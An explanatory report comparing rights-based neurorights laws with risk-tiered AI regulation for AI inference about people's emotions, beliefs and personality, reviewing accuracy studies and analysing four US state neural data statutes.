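# Rights-based and risk-based laws on AI inference about minds

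## What is inference about a mind, and what are the two ways of governing it?

Mental-state inference means using technology to produce a claim about what an identifiable person feels, believes, intends or is psychologically disposed to do. Computer systems base these claims on faces, voices, writing and phone use, and sometimes on brain recordings. Two kinds of law might limit the practice. Neurorights laws protect the brain and the data that devices collect from it. Risk-tiered AI laws, the best known of which is the European Union's AI Act, sort AI systems by the harm that lawmakers expect from them and set bans or duties for each level.

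*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes two versions of a case in which an employer uses a screening service that scores a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one, the score comes from neural signals recorded by a wearable device. In the other, it comes from the applicant's writing and old online posts. The trait, the range of accuracy, the hiring decision and how long the employer keeps the score are the same in both versions, and so is the obstacle the applicant faces. Yet the neural version may fall under a statute on neural data, while the text version may fall under general data protection law or under no special category.

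### What a law can regulate

A legislature that wants to help the applicant can regulate the data the service collects, the claim it produces, or how the employer uses that claim.

The data are of two broad kinds, neural and behavioural. Neural data come from measuring activity of the nervous system, though statutes differ on which parts of it count. Behavioural data come from what a person does or shows, such as text, voice, face, gaze and clicks. A rule about data can require consent before anyone records them. Horiuchi would extend such a rule to the conditions that draw the data out of people, because a system that covertly steers a conversation towards revealing answers does something objectionable before any score exists. A rule about the claim governs whether the applicant may see and dispute the score, how long the service may keep it, and to whom the service may sell it. A rule about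 use forbids or restricts a decision, such as turning her down for the job, wherever the score came from.

There is a reasonable argument for regulating how AI is used. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that lawmakers target AI systems' use cases and impact instead of their technical specifications, and that they rely on technical proxies sparingly. "Neural data" looks like such a proxy, since it stands in for whatever reveals a mind. Horiuchi considers regulating only activities and uses the most serious alternative to a rule about claims, but objects that people can share or repurpose a score before anyone makes a decision with it. By then, the record of how the service produced the score may be gone, leaving the applicant little evidence with which to challenge it.

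Without limits, a definition of mental-state inference would cover most of social life. On Horiuchi's account, technical processing must produce or materially shape a representation of a person, somebody must present or treat that representation as evidence about the person's mind, and the person must be identifiable. A heart-rate reading measures only the body, but it becomes mental-state inference when software turns it into a report of anxiety. A shop's prediction, based on earlier purchases, that a customer will click on running shoes falls outside the definition because it forecasts conduct. An interviewer's impression that an applicant seemed tense also falls outside it, because no machine is involved.

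The click is the hard case because a recommendation system could respond to something very like low mood through numbers that no engineer has ever named. Horiuchi looks to function here, so a score called "engagement" or "propensity" still falls within the definition if the company's documents or actual practice give it a mental meaning. That works where such evidence exists, but it is much less clear what a regulator would find if nobody at the company has given the numbers any meaning.

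An inference counts under this definition even if it is false. Horiuchi therefore avoids the phrase "mental data", which suggests that a fallible output is a sample of somebody's mind. The applicant can claim legal protection against her score without conceding that the score is right.

### Harm from wrong inferences and from right ones

If the score is wrong, the applicant loses a job over a trait she does not have. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023), a study of the legal tools governments apply to AI, reports that some hiring software changed candidates' scores when they had a bookshelf behind them or wore glasses or a headscarf. A worthless score does harm only when an institution relies on it, and Horiuchi calls this route to harm the error pathway.

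The success pathway starts with an inference that is right, or right often enough to be useful. Suppose the applicant has had depression and has told nobody at work. An accurate score reveals the depression, and an employer, insurer or advertiser can then exploit this.

Better accuracy reduces the harm from wrong inferences but can increase the harm from correct ones, because a more reliable score is more useful to anyone who wants to watch or influence people. A law that required only proof of accuracy would still allow accurate systems to operate covertly, and one that required only consent would allow a worthless test if the applicant had agreed to it. The evidence for these two pathways to harm is uneven. The studies of text and phone data that Horiuchi cites measured how well systems predict traits or moods, but did not track what an employer or seller then did with the result.

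### Where neurorights came from

Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, traces the term "neuroright" to April 2017 and to work he and Roberto Andorno published on human rights and neuroscience. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, started with what brain scanners and consumer headsets could already do. In one experiment, researchers could tell from brain activity, with 70% accuracy, whether a person secretly intended to add or subtract two numbers.

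They proposed four rights. Cognitive liberty, in the form they defended, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental integrity protects against unauthorised and harmful manipulation of neural signals, and psychological continuity protects a person's identity from being altered by others without consent. Mental privacy, the right most directly relevant to inference, covers brain information "recorded by a neurodevice and shared across the digital ecosystem".

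Ienca and Andorno drew the line at the device because people ordinarily keep their thoughts private by choosing what to say, whereas a headset can record signals that its wearer neither controls nor notices. Brain data are also hard to separate from the neural activity that generates them, so protection has to begin with that activity, before any data are recorded. They knew that interrogators and polygraph operators had threatened mental privacy long before headsets did, but they considered the proxies those methods relied on, such as speech, behaviour and pulse, too inaccurate to support sound conclusions about a mind.

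That last step is an empirical judgement about the techniques of the time, so the case for a right tied to devices weakens as inference from behaviour improves. Ienca's 2021 article describes mental privacy more broadly, as protection for mental information "however collected or inferred", and uses "neuroprivacy" only for neural data.

The idea reached legislators through *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, a comment published in *Nature* in November 2017. Yuste, Goering and colleagues (2017) wrote it on behalf of a group of neuroscientists, ethicists, clinicians and engineers, including representatives of Google and the neurotechnology firm Kernel. They asked for neurorights clauses in international treaties. They also argued that neural data should not leave a device without explicit opt-in consent, and that governments should regulate its sale as strictly as the sale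 of organs. Ienca credits the comment with turning an academic analysis into policy advocacy and says it had its greatest effect in Chile.

Yuste and colleagues also saw a gap in their own scheme. Neural data from people who agree to share it, combined with large numbers of searches and fitness records, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who refuse. They proposed restricting trade in the neural data, but that restriction does not cover the searches or fitness records.

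Neurorights take a rights-based approach. The law protects a person's interest, and anyone who wants to interfere with it needs her consent or some other justification. If they interfere without one, she is entitled to a remedy. Some lawyers object that new rights like these weaken the old ones. Ienca and Andorno responded by applying tests from the international lawyer Philip Alston, including that a new right must add something to existing law and be precise enough to create identifiable duties.

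### Where risk tiers came from

The EU's version of risk-tiered AI law builds, as Kaminski notes, on product safety law, which requires manufacturers to make sure their goods meet safety requirements before selling them. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021) describes an early version from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper. A system would count as high-risk if both its sector and its intended use carried significant risks, though the Commission left room to treat some purposes, such as hiring, as high-risk in any sector. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to ARTICLE 19's *Europe artificial intelligence act must protect freedom of expression and privacy*, the proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks, allowed high-risk systems onto the market subject to mandatory requirements and a conformity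 assessment, and imposed transparency duties where risks were limited.

The risk-based approach acts mostly before anyone has suffered harm, and Kaminski collects the arguments for doing so. A person who sues afterward has to trace her loss to an opaque system that takes expensive experts to understand and whose errors its programmers may not have foreseen. Many AI harms are also small, spread over many people, or still to come. In hiring, for example, a rejected applicant might sue for discrimination, but winning would get a remedy only for her. A regulator who treats the same fault as a product of bad training data can require the developer to fix it for every applicant.

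### Rights against risks

Writing for the digital rights organisation Access Now two months before the Commission's proposal, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé argued that the risk-based approach rests on a misunderstanding of human rights. They wrote that risk assessment suits a company weighing dangers to its own operations, but that the Commission would have companies weigh those operational risks against other people's rights, with every incentive to play the danger down. A harmful system wrongly classified as low-risk would escape scrutiny. They considered some systems, including certain forms of "behavioural prediction", incompatible with human rights under any safeguards, so lowering the risk would not make them acceptable. They wanted a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every AI application, with the burden of proof on whoever wished to develop or deploy it, and bans on the worst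 applications.

The argument about incentives is strong, but the claim that rights are "non-negotiable" goes further than human rights law. Ienca and Andorno point out that most rights, including privacy, are relative, so a state may limit them when this is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Courts that apply rights therefore weigh interests too. The difference is that whoever interferes with a right must justify the interference to someone else.

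Kaminski's critique is more sympathetic to risk regulation, since she has argued for some of its tools. Risk regulation, she writes, usually assumes that a technology will be used and tries to fix it, even when it may be better not to use it. It can present political choices as technical ones. Because it looks at effects across populations, a benefit to many can hide a grave injury to a few. In its formal version, it multiplies the probability of an event by the measurable harm. This works for a lost salary, but poorly for the exposure of a past depression or the indignity of having an employer's software search one's face for weakness. Kaminski adds that AI risk regulation aims largely at making systems work better. That aim is awkward for inference about minds, because a better classifier reduces the harm from wrong inferences (the error pathway) but may increase the harm from correct ones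 (the success pathway).

Defenders of tiers say that classification can serve rights. The EU's data protection authorities argued this during the negotiations over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In a statement that Access Now quotes, they said that risk offers "a scalable and proportionate approach to compliance", while people keep their rights whatever the level of risk. On that reading, a tier determines only how much a company must do. Access Now came close to agreeing in another piece, where it wrote that the reason to identify risks at all "is to better protect our rights". Rights groups have also used the tiers to seek protection. In a civil society statement that Amnesty International (2021) published, they asked lawmakers to put into the banned tier any emotion recognition system that claims to infer emotions and mental states from physical, physiological, behavioural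 or biometric data. Such a ban gives people much of what an absolute right would, but through a risk-based law.

The remaining disagreement is about who does the classifying and what an injured person gets. The defence of tiers is weakest on compensation. The AI risk laws and proposals that Kaminski examined left existing liability in place but added no compensation, and most gave individuals no right to contest a decision. She does not think this is inevitable, and suggests two tools that lawmakers have neglected, conditional licences and liability.

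### Comparing laws that mix the two

Hardly any law is purely rights-based or purely risk-based. Kaminski describes the GDPR as combining risk regulation with individual rights. Advocates of neurorights also combine the two. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025), in *Mental privacy*, ask for lasting user control over neural data, along with mandatory risk assessments, monitoring of consumer headsets after sale, and temporary moratoria on the most controversial devices. Whether a statute speaks of rights or risks is therefore a poor guide to what it would do for the applicant, and four tests are more useful.

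Coverage is whether a law applies to her score, given the data behind it, what it is meant to show about her, and how the employer uses it. Timing is when a duty begins, which may be before the service collects anything, before the employer decides, or only after she has lost the job. Remedy is what she can obtain, such as deletion, correction or money, and whether she has a private right of action, meaning she can sue without waiting for a public authority to act.

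Resistance to evasion, the least familiar of the tests, measures how easily a company can escape a law through a change that makes no difference to the applicant. The screening service might switch from the headset to her old posts, or rename instability "retention risk". The employer might have a manager sign off on each score without reading it. Horiuchi proposes a source-neutral rule, which applies to a claim about a mind whatever data it came from. The rule is meant to stop the switch from headset to posts, but it could still leave her without a remedy. A right to sue over neural data would not help her once the service had moved to text.

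## How well can AI systems infer mental states from behaviour?

A screening service can switch from a headset to an applicant's old posts only if employers will pay for scores based on those posts. Whether they will depends on what the service claims to infer. Recent language models identify people's politics from ordinary writing fairly well. Their inferences about personality match people's own accounts only loosely, and their inferences about emotion often fail to match what people say they feel.

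Every accuracy figure also depends on the ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct. Nobody can observe another person's feelings or beliefs directly, so researchers use people's self-reports or observers' labels. The same system can be accurate when measured against one and inaccurate when measured against the other.

### Emotion

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes between the emotion a writer felt, the emotion the writer expressed and the emotion a reader perceived. Research on emotion in text commonly uses readers' labels because they are easy to crowdsource in large numbers. A system trained on these labels learns to predict how readers would label a text.

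El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much this matters for speech. They trained models on observers' labels for podcast clips, then applied them to 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight after talking. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In judging how calm or excited a speaker was, a model working from audio reached .48 against observers' labels but only .03 against the speakers' own ratings. Most models reached about .3 on how positive or negative the speakers felt. Human observers' averaged labels also showed no agreement with the speakers on excitement, and reached .35 on positive or negative feeling.

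The models did much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. On the monologues rated most personally significant, one language model reached .8 for positive or negative feeling. The same model had assigned those ratings, so the result needs an independent check. If the result holds up, models infer emotion best from the material people have most reason to keep private.

The gap also appears in video and in writing. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model that interprets images described the emotions of users working with a robot. Its descriptions scored .86 for similarity in meaning to observers' descriptions, but .69 for similarity to the users' own reports. The users reported their emotions only after the robot had finished handing them objects, so faulty memory may explain part of the difference.

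*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models and human readers infer emotions from writing. The researchers asked 123 American social media users to label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and a neutral option. They compared the models' and readers' answers with these labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when correct labels are missed or wrong ones are added. Language models scored highest, but still poorly, at .40. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored .32, and other readers .28. Even these scores may overstate how well models and readers infer feelings, because participants labelled the emotions they thought a post expressed, which can differ from what they felt when writing it.

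Doubts about reading emotion from faces predate these models. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of research on facial movements. According to Horiuchi's summary, these movements sometimes accompany particular emotions but are not reliable or specific enough to diagnose an emotion regardless of context. EU lawmakers later relied on similar doubts when they restricted emotion recognition.

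Newer systems partly overcome that objection because they can combine a face with words, voice and surroundings. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) tested 19 models on a task that let them name any emotion instead of choosing from a fixed list. They scored 55.6% from video, 54.8% from text and 47.2% from audio, and scored higher with text and video together than with either alone. Extra context makes the labels more accurate, but the studies of speech and posts suggest that it does not eliminate the difference between how people seem and how they feel.

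*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) argues that some disagreement among annotators would remain however many took part, because many expressions are ambiguous. A system may therefore detect a real difference in mood between two groups while its label for any one member remains unsettled, however confident the system is. The paper defines an emotion's meaning as the spread of labels that annotators give it, so its argument shows a limit on what observers can settle. It leaves open how well a system trained on self-reports might do.

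### Belief and intention

Political allegiance is easier to check than emotion because many people declare it. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 Debate.org members who identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats. GPT-4o inferred their party from what they wrote outside the politics category with an F1 of .69, where random guessing would score .50. It reached .80 on Reddit, but the researchers had assigned those party labels themselves, choosing users whose comments won approval in one of two partisan forums, so the test favoured people whose politics were obvious.

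Much of GPT-4o's accuracy on Reddit came from pooling its guesses. It scored .61 when it saw only a user's comments in a single non-political forum, and .80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across forums. It was also more accurate when it was more confident, scoring near chance on texts in the lowest confidence group and above .80 on those in the highest. A campaign can therefore contact only the people about whom the model is confident.

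Results were weaker in India, where voters choose among many parties. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) gave an open model the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 Indian users and compared its answers with a survey. The best weighted F1 scores were .52 for voting preference, from ChatGPT logs, and .83 for religion, from YouTube searches. Weighted F1 counts larger groups more heavily, so if most of the 212 shared a religion, a model could have scored well by naming it every time.

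Zaman and Garimella also cite earlier work by Robin Staab and colleagues, who found that language models could infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. Attributes such as age or home country are facts about a person's life, so inferring them accurately does not show that a model can do the same for beliefs. Errors about such facts can still show how a model reasons. In a larger sample from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, Zaman and Garimella's model misidentified 165 of 360 women as men, largely because it associated technical subjects with men. A model that relies on stereotypes to infer gender may well rely on them to infer temperament too.

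Evidence about intention is more limited. A proper test would record what a person means to do, have a system guess it, and ideally check later whether the person did it. The Indian voting question comes close, but Zaman and Garimella collected their data in 2026, after the 2024 election it concerned. A model's success at guessing someone's party gives little support to a vendor's claim that it can detect an employee's intention to resign.

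### Lasting disposition

The applicant's score for emotional instability is meant to measure a lasting disposition. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is closest to what the screening service claims to measure. Most studies report the correlation between a model's scores and people's answers to a questionnaire, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

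The strongest recent results come from studying people who spoke freely for research. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with participants' self-reports about as closely as, or more closely than, established benchmarks such as ratings by people who know them. They also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The University of Michigan's press release on the study, *Say what's on your mind*, gives a sample of more than 160 people and suggests that AI may understand them better than close family and friends do, but acknowledges that the study did not test the models against friends' or relatives' judgements.

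*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports similar agreement for psychiatric symptoms. Models that rated a few minutes of recorded speech reached an average correlation of .42 with self-reports. Earlier research had found correlations of .43 to .45 between self-reports and ratings by people such as relatives and clinicians.

Other material has given weaker results. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews from research on stressful life events. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) and *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) used Facebook data.

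| Study | People and material | Ground truth | Correlation with self-reports | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 518 US adults, interview transcripts | 10-question self-report | At most .27 | Agreement on low, moderate or high categories was close to chance |
| Marengo and colleagues | 1,214 Italian users, two years of Facebook activity | 10-question self-report | .18 (neuroticism) to .31 (openness) | The two models correlated .58 to .83 with each other |
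| Peters and Matz | 1,000 users, 200 Facebook status updates each | 100-question self-report | Average .29 | Friends' ratings correlated .30 with self-reports, in a subset of 68 people |

The interview result may understate what the models can do. Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words from the transcripts before the models saw them, and words like "I" and "not" can carry information about a speaker. However, GPT-5-Mini, the most recent model they tried, did no better than GPT-4.1-Mini.

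The scores from Marengo and colleagues' two models matched each other far more closely than they matched the users' questionnaire answers. Both models may have picked up something real that a questionnaire with two questions per trait missed, or they may share stereotypes. Peters and Matz give some reason to suspect stereotypes. Their models rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although the women's own answers showed no such differences. The models also missed the higher neuroticism that the women did report. A vendor's claim that its scores are consistent could therefore be true but provide little evidence that the scores are right.

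A company can also infer personality more accurately by steering the conversation. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 inferred the personalities of 600 Americans from different kinds of chat. The average correlation was about .45 when the chatbot was instructed to assess the user, and lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the original paper, points out that a chatbot can draw out relevant information, which is impossible with old posts. Customising the model also helps. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, more customised models agreed better with self-reports, and models without task-specific training did worst. Results from off-the-shelf models may therefore understate how well a testing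 company could infer personality if it had thousands of scored applications to train on.

Balliu and colleagues, whose study Horiuchi summarises, followed a group of people over time and used passively collected smartphone data, rather than writing, to predict how each person's depression rose and fell. An employer screening applicants would face a different task, because it would need to pick out depressed people among strangers rather than track changes in someone with a long record.

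### What a weak inference is worth

Suppose a company scores people for neuroticism, the scores correlate .3 with the trait, and both follow a bell curve. The scores then account for 9% (.3 squared) of the variation in neuroticism between people. If the company picks two people at random, the one with the higher score will be the more neurotic about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Now the company lists the 100,000 people with the highest scores. About 21,600 of them belong to the most neurotic tenth of the population, so an employer who rejected everyone on the list for being in that tenth would be wrong about nearly four in five.

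The same list could still be useful to an advertiser. A random list of 100,000 people would include only 10,000 from the most neurotic tenth, and using the scores more than doubles that number. If each message costs 10 cents, contacting either list costs $10,000, but the scores reduce the cost of reaching each intended person from $1 to about 46 cents.

When a condition is rare, a yes-or-no classifier can be right about most people even though most of those it flags do not have the condition. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 applicants have depression, a base rate of 5%, and that a classifier correctly classifies 80% of applicants with depression and 80% of those without it. It flags 400 applicants with depression and 1,900 without it, so only 17% of the 2,300 flagged applicants are depressed. The vendor can still advertise 80% accuracy, although a system that flagged no one would be 95% accurate.

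Those 2,300 names are valuable to someone selling to people with depression, because reaching 400 such people by choosing at random would take about 8,000 messages. A regulator who looked only at errors about individuals would judge both systems poor and might miss why companies would pay for them.

### Brain decoding

The ground-truth problem also applies to brain recordings, though their neural origin may matter legally. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct pictures that people imagine. Researchers cannot see an imagined picture, so they score the reconstruction against a stand-in, such as an image the participant memorised earlier. Published results for five decoders were 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for pictures people were looking at. Zhang and colleagues treat this gap only as a warning sign, because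 the figures do not come from one controlled comparison.

Image generators add another difficulty because they can produce a realistic picture from almost no brain signal. Researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by generating many images and selecting the best.

Every reconstruction in the review that was scored against a target image used functional MRI, which requires the participant to lie in a scanner. A consumer headset would more plausibly use EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on turning EEG into images, text or sound suffers from small datasets and a lack of standard benchmarks, and that a system that works for one person often fails for another. One dataset it lists covers 6,681 Chinese sentences but only three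 people.

Base rates also matter. Activity in a brain region does not establish that a person is afraid if the same region is active in many other states. Horiuchi notes that such an inference depends on how selective the region is and how likely the state was beforehand. The add-or-subtract experiment that Ienca and Andorno cited offered only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

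Decoding also depends on the participant. Han and Chen, whose work Horiuchi draws on, argue that what a brain-computer interface can read depends on the task, calibration to the individual, and whether she cooperates or resists. An applicant would have to wear the headset and might have to sit through calibration. Analysing her old posts requires nothing more from her, and Peters and Matz found that with as few as 20 status updates, their models achieved a substantial share of the accuracy they reached with 200.

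## Do US neural data laws reach inference from behaviour?

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2024 and 2025 that give neural data special protection. None of their definitions of neural data covers a mood or personality score based on what somebody wrote. A few other clauses in the same privacy laws do cover such scores, mostly when the scores concern health. In September 2026, California also restricted AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions.

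All four legislatures amended an existing privacy law by adding neural data to the kinds of data that companies must handle with extra care. The amendments define neural data, while the older law mostly determines who must comply and what they must do. A company can therefore avoid the requirements if its data falls outside the definition or if the older law doesn't apply to the company.

The definitions rely on the anatomical distinction between the central and peripheral nervous systems. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. The peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body, including those that move muscles and help regulate the heartbeat. Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, compared the four laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The laws' main terms are as follows.

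| State | In force from | Nervous system covered | Main duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 7 August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Obtain consent before processing | Organisations that process data on more than 100,000 people a year, or that profit from selling data on at least 25,000 |
| California | 1 January 2025 | Central and peripheral, except what a business infers from nonneural information | Limit use when a consumer demands it | For-profit businesses with revenue above $25 million, data dealings involving 100,000 residents or households, or half their revenue from selling data |
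| Montana | 1 October 2025 | Central and peripheral, except nonneural information | Obtain express consent, and separate consent for transfer, marketing or sale | Organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | 1 July 2026 | Central only | Obtain consent before processing or sale | Companies that process any sensitive data, with exemptions |

Colorado bars a company from processing a user's sensitive data without her consent, while California allows it until she exercises her right to limit use. Even after she objects, the business may keep using the data for whatever an average customer would reasonably expect from the service, as Mahoney (2024) explained to the board of the state's privacy agency in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. For example, a mood-tracking headset could continue to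 track her moods.

### Colorado and the identification clause

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) defines neural data as information that comes from measuring activity in a person's central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process or help process. An earlier draft covered information that "concerns" such activity, according to the legislative summary reproduced in BillSponsor's *Colorado House Bill 1058* (2024). The change matters for behavioural data because a diary entry about a panic attack, for example, arguably concerns the writer's nervous system but does not come from measuring it.

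The placement of Colorado's definition of neural data creates a harder problem. The state requires consent for "sensitive data", and the 2024 act adds "biological data", which "includes neural data", to that category. But data count as biological only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. If that condition also applies to neural data, a company needs consent to recognise a user by her brain signals but not to estimate her mood from them.

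Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, reads the act as applying an identification requirement to neural data, and doubts that it covers many consumer products, if any, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. The National Law Review points out that the definition of neural data contains no identification requirement of its own. The act's opening declaration supports this more protective reading, because it lists biological data and neural data as separate additions to sensitive data and finds that neural data always contain information that may link them to an individual. The operative clause, however, adds only biological data.

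Colorado's legislators clearly had mental-state inference in mind, since they mention "mental states, emotions, and cognitive functioning" in their findings. A court might interpret the law in line with that purpose. Until one does, a company that reads moods from a headset has a serious defence based on the law's wording.

### California and nonneural information

California's SB 1223 covers information that comes from "measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", unless a business inferred it from "nonneural information". The statute does not define "nonneural information", but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024), an analysis written for legislators before they voted, explains what the drafters meant.

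Brain-recording equipment usually detects the nearby effects of neurons, such as electrical activity at the scalp or changes in the brain's blood oxygen, rather than the neurons themselves. The committee treated these readings as neural and effects further downstream, such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate, as nonneural. It considered this exclusion necessary because all human behaviour results from nervous system activity, so any measurement of a person could otherwise count as sensitive.

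As a result, two products can be used to infer the same thing about a person when only one of them counts as using neural data. A program that estimates a driver's stress from an EEG headset counts, but one that estimates it from her pupils and breathing does not, even if its estimates are better.

Victory notes a second condition in California, where heightened protection applies only when a business collects or processes sensitive information to infer "characteristics about a consumer". This condition weakens protection much less than Colorado's identification clause does, because inference is the use that threatens mental privacy. It spares a game that uses a headset only to move a cursor from the extra duties, but still covers a company that scores its users' personalities. A company's best remaining argument against coverage would be that a passing mood is not a characteristic.

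### Montana and genetic testing companies

Montana's definition is the most broadly worded. The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) covers information that neurotechnologies capture, information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, and "data associated with neural activity". But it excludes nonneural information and gives the same three examples of it as the California committee. Because Montana's examples are in the statute, a company can rely on them without a committee's explanation.

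But the legislature put this definition into its Genetic Information Privacy Act without changing that act's definition of "entity", which covers only those that sell genetic tests directly to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. A headset maker that never handles genetic data therefore has no consent duties to its Montana customers. Victory suggests that the drafters may have kept the old wording by accident. The act's definition of "express consent" supports this, because it still refers to a person's response to a notice about genetic data and doesn't mention neurotechnology.

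Under the act, a government agency in Montana needs a specific state law, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena before it collects or uses neurotechnology data. This requirement does not depend on the act's definition of an entity.

### Connecticut and the central nervous system

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), which began as SB 1295, covers information generated by "measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system". A parallel bill that year, *Substitute Bill No. 1356* (LegiPlex), would have covered the peripheral nervous system too.

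Unlike California's and Montana's laws, Connecticut's does not expressly exclude inferred or nonneural data. A lawyer could therefore argue that software which estimates brain activity from typing "measures" the brain. Victory thinks the definition probably covers only EEG and similar tools. This is the better reading, because such software measures keystrokes and only infers brain activity from them.

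Connecticut's law covers the widest range of companies. Any business that processes sensitive data must comply, however few customers it has, unless it does so only to complete a payment or belongs to an exempt group such as insurers, nonprofits and universities. The consent clause is badly written. It bars a company from processing sensitive data "unless such processing is reasonably necessary" for its purpose "and without obtaining the consumer's consent". The legislature probably meant to require both necessity and consent, but in their chart Spivack and Victory treat necessity as an exception to consent. Their reading would let a company process sensitive data without consent whenever its product needed the data.

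### Four devices against four definitions

The table below applies the states' definitions of neural data to particular products. "Yes" means only that a product's data meet the definition. Colorado's identification clause or Montana's definition of an entity could still leave those data unprotected.

| Source of data | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
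| Muscle-sensing wristband | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Heart-rate watch | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Typed message | No | No | No | No |

The wristband is the most difficult case. It detects electrical activity in the forearm when nerves activate the muscles, so that the wearer can control a computer with small gestures. A consumer could argue that the wristband measures the peripheral nervous system, because the muscle signal closely follows the nerve signal. The manufacturer could reply that it measures motor activity, which Montana's statute and California's committee both class as nonneural. Connecticut's law avoids the dispute by excluding the peripheral nervous system.

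Heart rate is a less direct effect of nerve activity. Neither Montana's list of exclusions nor the California committee's mentions it, but both lists only give examples, and heart rate is similar enough to breathing rate that a court would probably exclude it too. Colorado has no such exclusion, so the question there is whether counting heartbeats amounts to measuring the activity of the nerves that help regulate them.

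A typed message does not qualify as neural data under any of the state laws, because a program that reads the words analyses language and does not measure nerve activity. Colorado's wording might leave some room to argue that the speed and rhythm of typing qualify, since they reflect nerve signals to the hands. It leaves almost no room to argue the same for the meaning of the words, which language models use to infer politics or personality.

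### The industry's case, and the advocates' agreement

Technology companies fought over these definitions more than over the principle. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration*, TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, stayed neutral on Colorado's bill and at first seemed likely to do the same in California. It later opposed California's SB 1223 unless legislators amended it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

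The committee's analysis reproduces the coalition's objections to covering the peripheral nervous system. The coalition wrote that peripheral activity cannot reveal a person's inner thoughts, which come from the brain. It also argued that because people use peripheral nerves to speak and move, a law covering those nerves could make almost any record of behaviour sensitive. Data on how someone moves a mouse would qualify, and car makers would have less reason to develop systems that monitor drivers' eyes for fatigue. The coalition wanted a definition limited to technologies that measure brain activity directly.

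The claim about inner thoughts is too narrow, because the law is also concerned with emotion. Victory notes that a rise in heart and breathing rate at a particular moment can reveal stress or arousal. The worry about breadth is stronger, since few people would want to manage consent requests for mouse movements. But the breadth comes from defining data by their origin in the nervous system, and a rule that applied regardless of the data's source would avoid it.

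California's legislators kept the peripheral nervous system in the definition of neural data but, in the version of 26 June 2024, excluded anything inferred from nonneural information. They also dropped a definition of "neurotechnology" modelled partly on Colorado's device wording. The committee found that definition circular because neural data were whatever neurotechnology could measure, and neurotechnology was whatever could measure neural data.

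The main advocates of neurorights now defend the exclusion. The Neurorights Foundation, which sponsored SB 1223, wrote a briefing note called *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that reached Vermont's legislature in April 2026. The note advises states to protect neural data alone and leave out data "inferred from nonneural information gathered by biosensors", because such data are "much less sensitive" and because each kind has its own corporate interests ready to oppose a bill. It also cites a policy that the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted in June 2025, which opposes widening the definition and describes biosensor data as a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

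This is plausible as political advice. The narrow bills passed with almost no opposition, including votes of 38 to 0 and 76 to 0 in California. The foundation also says that all four states considered and rejected the broader approach. The drafting history supports that claim more clearly for California than for Connecticut. The foundation took no part in Connecticut, and the visible change there was that the bill dropped the peripheral nervous system.

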